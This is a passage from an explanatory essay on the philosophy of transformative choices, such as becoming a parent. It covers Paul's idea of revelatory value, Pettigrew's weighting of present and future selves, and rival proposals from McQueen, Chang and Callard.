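The choice therefore depends on the weights, and it is hard to say how to set them. One option is to count every year of life equally. Suppose the chooser has had their present preferences for ten years and would be a parent for the next forty. If only future years count, the present self has almost no weight and the chooser should have a child. Pettigrew's formula also allows weights for past selves. If the past ten years count too, the chooser's present preferences get a weight of 10/50, or 1/5, and the chooser should stay childless.

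Another option is to give more weight to selves whose values resemble the chooser's present ones. Pettigrew sees the appeal of this for a left-wing voter who may become right-wing and doesn't want to vote now on behalf of that future self. But it also lets a childless person dismiss the parent they would become merely for being different, and he thinks something has gone wrong if they refuse to adopt a child on that basis. Asking which preferences the person wants to have doesn't help either, because those wishes can also change. A person who came to value family above friends would probably also be glad to have that preference.

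In an earlier blog post, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014), Pettigrew tried to use the kind of value at stake to determine whether a person should choose by their present or future values. Someone deciding whether to join a 20-year waiting list for a water park should go by how much they will like water parks in 20 years. Someone who expects their politics to shift should choose a future immigration policy by their present moral views, because they now think the views they will hold later are wrong. Friendships and careers are less clear, since people care about having them even when they are not enjoying them. For these, Pettigrew added up the values of the present and future selves, so that a preference counted for more the longer the person would hold it.

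In the comments, Paul asked about a happily childless woman whose preferences would reverse if she had a child. Pettigrew replied that an exact reversal would make the options equal, but that she should have the child if, as a parent, she would value parenthood twice as much as she now values being childless. Paul objected that the woman must then replace her current self with a new kind of self to maximize expected utility, even though she has no desire to be a parent.

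The later, weighted version lets the woman avoid this result by favoring her present self, but it does not settle whether she should. It also treats her selves rather like separate people. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, describes Pettigrew's method as a way of combining the judgments of a group. But the members of an ordinary group all exist before they decide, whereas the woman's parental self will exist only if she has the child, so it is unclear why that self's preferences should count in deciding whether to have one.

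Adding the selves' utilities together also requires a common scale. As Randell explains, Pettigrew's 2019 book measures utilities by the gambles a person would accept. On a scale where the best outcome is 10 and the worst is 0, an outcome is worth 7.5 to someone who is indifferent between getting it for certain and taking a gamble with a 75% chance of the best outcome and a 25% chance of the worst. This method compares one self's utilities with each other, but the choice of 10 and 0 is arbitrary. Doubling all the parental self's numbers would leave that self's preferences unchanged, but parenthood would then count as 18 in the illustration, and having a child would have the higher total whenever the present self's weight was below 5/8.

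Randell adds that risk can be part of what makes an experience valuable, as in mountaineering, and that this method misses such value because it measures outcomes as if they were certain. Steele and Stefánsson simply assume that a person's present and future values are comparable. A parent might be able to compare them by remembering life without a child, but someone deciding whether to have a child needs to make the comparison beforehand.

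## Choosing for the sake of discovery: Paul's proposal and its rivals

The repairs so far are all attempts to supply the value that the chooser doesn't know. Paul's own proposal leaves that value unknown. She proposes that a person considering parenthood ask whether they want to discover what being a parent is like and who they would become, rather than whether they would enjoy it. The value of making that discovery is its revelatory value. Villiger explains that a discovery can have this value whether the experience turns out to be good or bad.

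Paul keeps the expected-value procedure and changes only its inputs. As Bykvist's 2015 review describes the vampire case, the chooser evaluates *discovering* what it is like to be a vampire instead of evaluating what it is like. Someone who cannot value the experience itself may still know how much they want to discover it. Suppose someone values discovering what parenthood is like at 6 and keeping their present life at 4. Everyone who has a child finds out what having one is like, so the credence that having a child will bring the discovery is 1. The expected value of having a child is therefore 6, and this person should have one. Someone with the two values reversed should stay childless.

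The choice is meant to be authentic because the 6 and the 4 reflect the person's own preferences rather than coming from a survey or an expert. In the book, Paul tells the prospective parent that "you choose it in order to discover who you'll become" (quoted in McQueen 2017, *Choosing to be changed*).

Refusing can meet the same standard, because someone who would rather not find out, wanting to remain who they are, relies only on a preference they already hold. Paul uses this to defend childless people against the charge that they fail to see what is good for them. Even if they would be happier as parents, they can reasonably keep their current selves. Likewise, a person can refuse the bite even if they believe they would be happier as a vampire. Paul compares such people to the Savage in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, who claims the right to be unhappy.

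This defense seems to rely on more than a preference about discovery. Paul says that someone may refuse because they "prefer not to be that kind of self". To prefer that, the person must know something about that self, such as that it drinks blood and avoids the sun. That is a sensible reason to refuse, but the preference is about a life the person cannot picture. Paul replied to Collins that people have no real preferences about such lives. If a description is enough to justify refusing, it could presumably justify accepting too, and then the chooser might not need revelatory value.

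### Trying a durian and having a child

Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, accepts Paul's proposal when the choice is whether to try a new taste, such as durian, in a safe setting. Other people give conflicting reports about durian, and nothing important depends on the result, so a curious person has good reason to try it.

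Bykvist denies that the reasoning extends to large choices. A war may be unjust, and a child can damage a career. Some people argue that having an extra child may also leave a larger carbon footprint than any other choice, because that child may have children too. Bykvist thinks that in most cases it would sound "frivolous and self-absorbed" to say that one went to war, or had a child, to find out how it felt.

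McQueen argues that if an expectant mother said she became pregnant to discover what being a parent was like, most people would want to hear something more, such as that she wanted to love and care for a child. Similarly, a husband would not be satisfied if his wife said she married him "to find out what it would be like". Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, adds that choosing to have a child is mainly a choice about bringing someone into the world. Chang argues that it is odd to treat it as a choice about having an experience, and odder still to treat it as a choice about gaining knowledge.

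Paul has an answer to part of this objection. McQueen distinguishes two claims. The strong claim is that only the value of discovery can make a transformative choice rational. The weaker claim is that a person who wants to take the experience into account must do so through the value of discovering it, but can weigh other reasons too. McQueen thinks Paul holds the weaker claim, and Paul's later reply to Bykvist fits this reading. She agrees there that objective moral values should help to determine who people become, but says that they rarely settle these choices on their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry also suggests replying that the objection is a moral one and applies equally to people who have children out of self-interest.

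A couple who want to love and raise a child, and are also curious about parenthood, are surely doing nothing wrong, but in their case curiosity does little to justify the choice. McQueen would give curiosity a large role only as a tie-breaker, for someone whose other reasons are evenly balanced.

### The value of finding out

Even a person with no moral worries has to explain why the value of discovery (revelatory value) should decide the choice. By Paul's own argument, the unknown value of life as a parent could outweigh it, just as it could outweigh the wish to pass on one's genes. Villiger reports that nobody has yet explained why revelatory value should be an exception.

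A defender of Paul's proposal could say that someone who chooses for the sake of discovery is no longer deciding by how good the experience will be, so its unknown value does not matter. But someone who has a child to continue the family line could say the same, and Paul does not accept it from them. The curious person presumably also still cares whether they will be miserable.

It is also unclear what kind of value revelatory value is. Paul treats it as a subjective value, which suggests that it depends on what making the discovery is like. Bykvist objects that the chooser has not yet made the discovery and so cannot know what making it is like. Paul could answer that all discoveries feel much the same, but Bykvist found that learning how Vegemite tastes felt quite different from learning what it is like to be a parent. That answer also fits poorly with Paul's own view that what an experience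 is like can depend on what it is about.

Paul could say instead that new discoveries resemble old ones in the features that matter, so a person can use past discoveries to estimate the value of new ones. But the same would then be true of parenthood, as Bykvist inferred from the book's afterword, and Paul would not need to appeal to discovery.

Bykvist thinks most people care very little about how discoveries feel. Someone curious about durian wants to know how it tastes, and might want to know even if they expect it to be awful, perhaps to impress their friends. On this account, revelatory value is just the value of something a person wants to know. This version is more plausible, and it solves the problem of access, because people can usually tell whether they are curious. But it makes revelatory value an ordinary reason, which a person can weigh against morality and prudence without reframing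 the choice. On Paul's own principles, an unknown subjective value could be large enough to outweigh it.

Revelatory value is least helpful when every option is new. Suppose a student has to choose between medical school and the army. Either would teach them what an unfamiliar life is like, and either might change them. Paul says a person in this position must choose to discover one kind of life over another, but does not say how to make that choice. Her explanation of why the choice hurts, taken from the psychologists John McCoy and Tomer Ullman, is that the student has to give up a possible self forever without being able to see what that self's life would have been like.

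According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, the philosopher Agnes Callard objects that someone who values discovery for its own sake has no way to value one discovery more than another. If the student happens to be more curious about medicine, Paul's method can take that into account. But if asked why, the student would probably mention something they already know about doctors, such as the fact that doctors treat the sick. The choice would then rest on the known reasons that Paul considered insufficient.

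### Choosing for someone else

The adult Deaf man in Paul's talk who is considering a cochlear implant can at least ask whether he wants to discover what hearing is like. The parents of a deaf infant have to decide for their child, because children ideally receive the implant very young, usually before the age of three, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry. The choice affects the child's social world as well as their senses. Deaf and hearing communities each offer things that the other cannot, and disability advocates argue that being deaf is a difference rather than a misfortune.

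Paul discusses this case in the book. McQueen reports an objection by Shupe (2016), who points out that Paul's method tells the parents to ask what the discovery is worth to *them*. The child's experience of the implant matters most. The parents could try to choose discovery on the child's behalf, but an infant has no settled preference for discovery or for staying the same. The child will also grow into an unfamiliar life either way, deaf or hearing, so the parents face the same difficulty as the student with two careers.

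The child may be unable to settle the question later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, someone who grew up hearing cannot put a subjective value on the deaf life they might have had, nor can someone who grew up deaf put one on the hearing life, so neither could claim that they would have been better off with the other life. The entry suggests that the parents may therefore be able to choose either option without wronging anyone, but they would still need a reason to choose one over the other. The grown child's gratitude would not provide that reason, because the child's upbringing would have shaped the preferences behind the gratitude, much as the bite might have shaped the vampires' preferences.

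Shupe thinks most of Paul's other examples avoid this objection because the chooser is the person mainly affected. McQueen disagrees, and seems right about parenthood, which affects the child at least as much as the parent. The value of discovery may be more useful for explaining why people should let others make their own transformative choices. The same entry cites the philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi, who argues for a moral duty not to interfere when people choose such experiences to discover who they will become. That duty cannot guide the parents of a deaf infant, who decide for the child even if they do nothing.

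### Other ways to choose

Someone who finds discovery too weak a reason for a transformative choice could try to make the change more gradually. Edna Ullmann-Margalit doubted that anyone could make transformative choices rationally in the usual sense and suggested that people aim to be reasonable instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, this means avoiding sudden breaks and keeping the choice reversible for as long as possible. For example, a couple might live together before deciding whether to marry.

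This is sensible advice when a person can try something close to the final step. But a couple cannot have a child for a trial period, and the parents of a deaf infant cannot wait long to decide. Small steps can also change a person. Someone who has lived with a partner for five years judges marriage by preferences that those years helped form, so the question of whose preferences should count may still arise, though more gradually.

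Callard proposes that a person work towards a value they do not yet fully grasp. Someone who wants to become a wine connoisseur cannot yet taste what connoisseurs taste, but they can still take a class because they believe there is something to appreciate and expect to understand it better as they learn. Callard calls such provisional reasons proleptic. A couple can likewise spend years thinking and learning about parenthood before they try for a child. The decision to go ahead is then one moment in a longer change, which is less sudden than Paul supposes.

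Proleptic reasons could also guide the student choosing between medicine and the army, if the student already aspires to be a doctor. They help less if the student has no such aspiration or aspires to both careers. The proposal works better for learning to appreciate wine than for becoming a parent, because a wine learner can taste a little more each week and stop if it goes badly, while a couple may prepare for years and still be unsure what their own child will be like to live with.

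McQueen says people should choose by consulting the identity they already endorse, meaning their values, roles and commitments. Julia, for example, is a doctor in a small English town who is deciding whether to work in a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. She cannot know what the work would be like or how it would change her, but she values being a doctor and helping people in need, which gives her a reason to go whatever the experience is like. Similarly, a good friend gives up watching a football match to comfort someone whose mother has died, without first comparing how the two evenings would feel. Valuing family life and caring for others gives a person a reason to become a parent, while valuing solitude and regular travel gives a reason not to.

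Choosing according to one's identity gives more guidance than choosing for the sake of discovery, and the person could explain the decision to a partner or a child without embarrassment. Its main weakness is that a transformative experience may change that identity. McQueen replies that people who act with integrity want their choices to express who they are now, including their plans for who they will be. That ideal is reasonable, but it favors the present self's preferences, and Pettigrew asked whether the present self deserves that priority. McQueen also admits that an identity can be divided. Someone who values both family life and long periods alone may find that their identity supports either choice.

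Chang's advice is for someone in roughly that position. Suppose a person judges that having a child would be neither better nor worse for them than staying childless. If the options were equally good, any small improvement to one, such as a part-time nanny, would make it the better choice. For most people the nanny would probably not decide the choice, so the options are not equally good either. Chang calls such options "on a par".

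Chang argues that when options are on a par, a person can create a new reason by committing to one of them. Someone who commits to forming a bond with a child, for example, would then have most reason to become a parent. Chang distinguishes this from drifting into parenthood because all one's friends are having children, and from picking arbitrarily. The commitment itself changes the person, before any child arrives.

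Chang argues that commitment can decide a choice only when the other reasons do not, so people cannot justify just anything by committing to it. If having a child would make someone suicidal, no commitment could make it the right choice. But this restriction requires the chooser to know that the other reasons do not decide the matter. If the unknown value of parenthood could outweigh everything else, one option could be far better than the other without the person being able to tell. Chang thinks people can roughly value parenthood by its objective goods, such as a loving family, even if they do not know what it will feel like. Paul holds that there is no such value to compare, so only someone who has already rejected that part of Paul's argument can use Chang's method.
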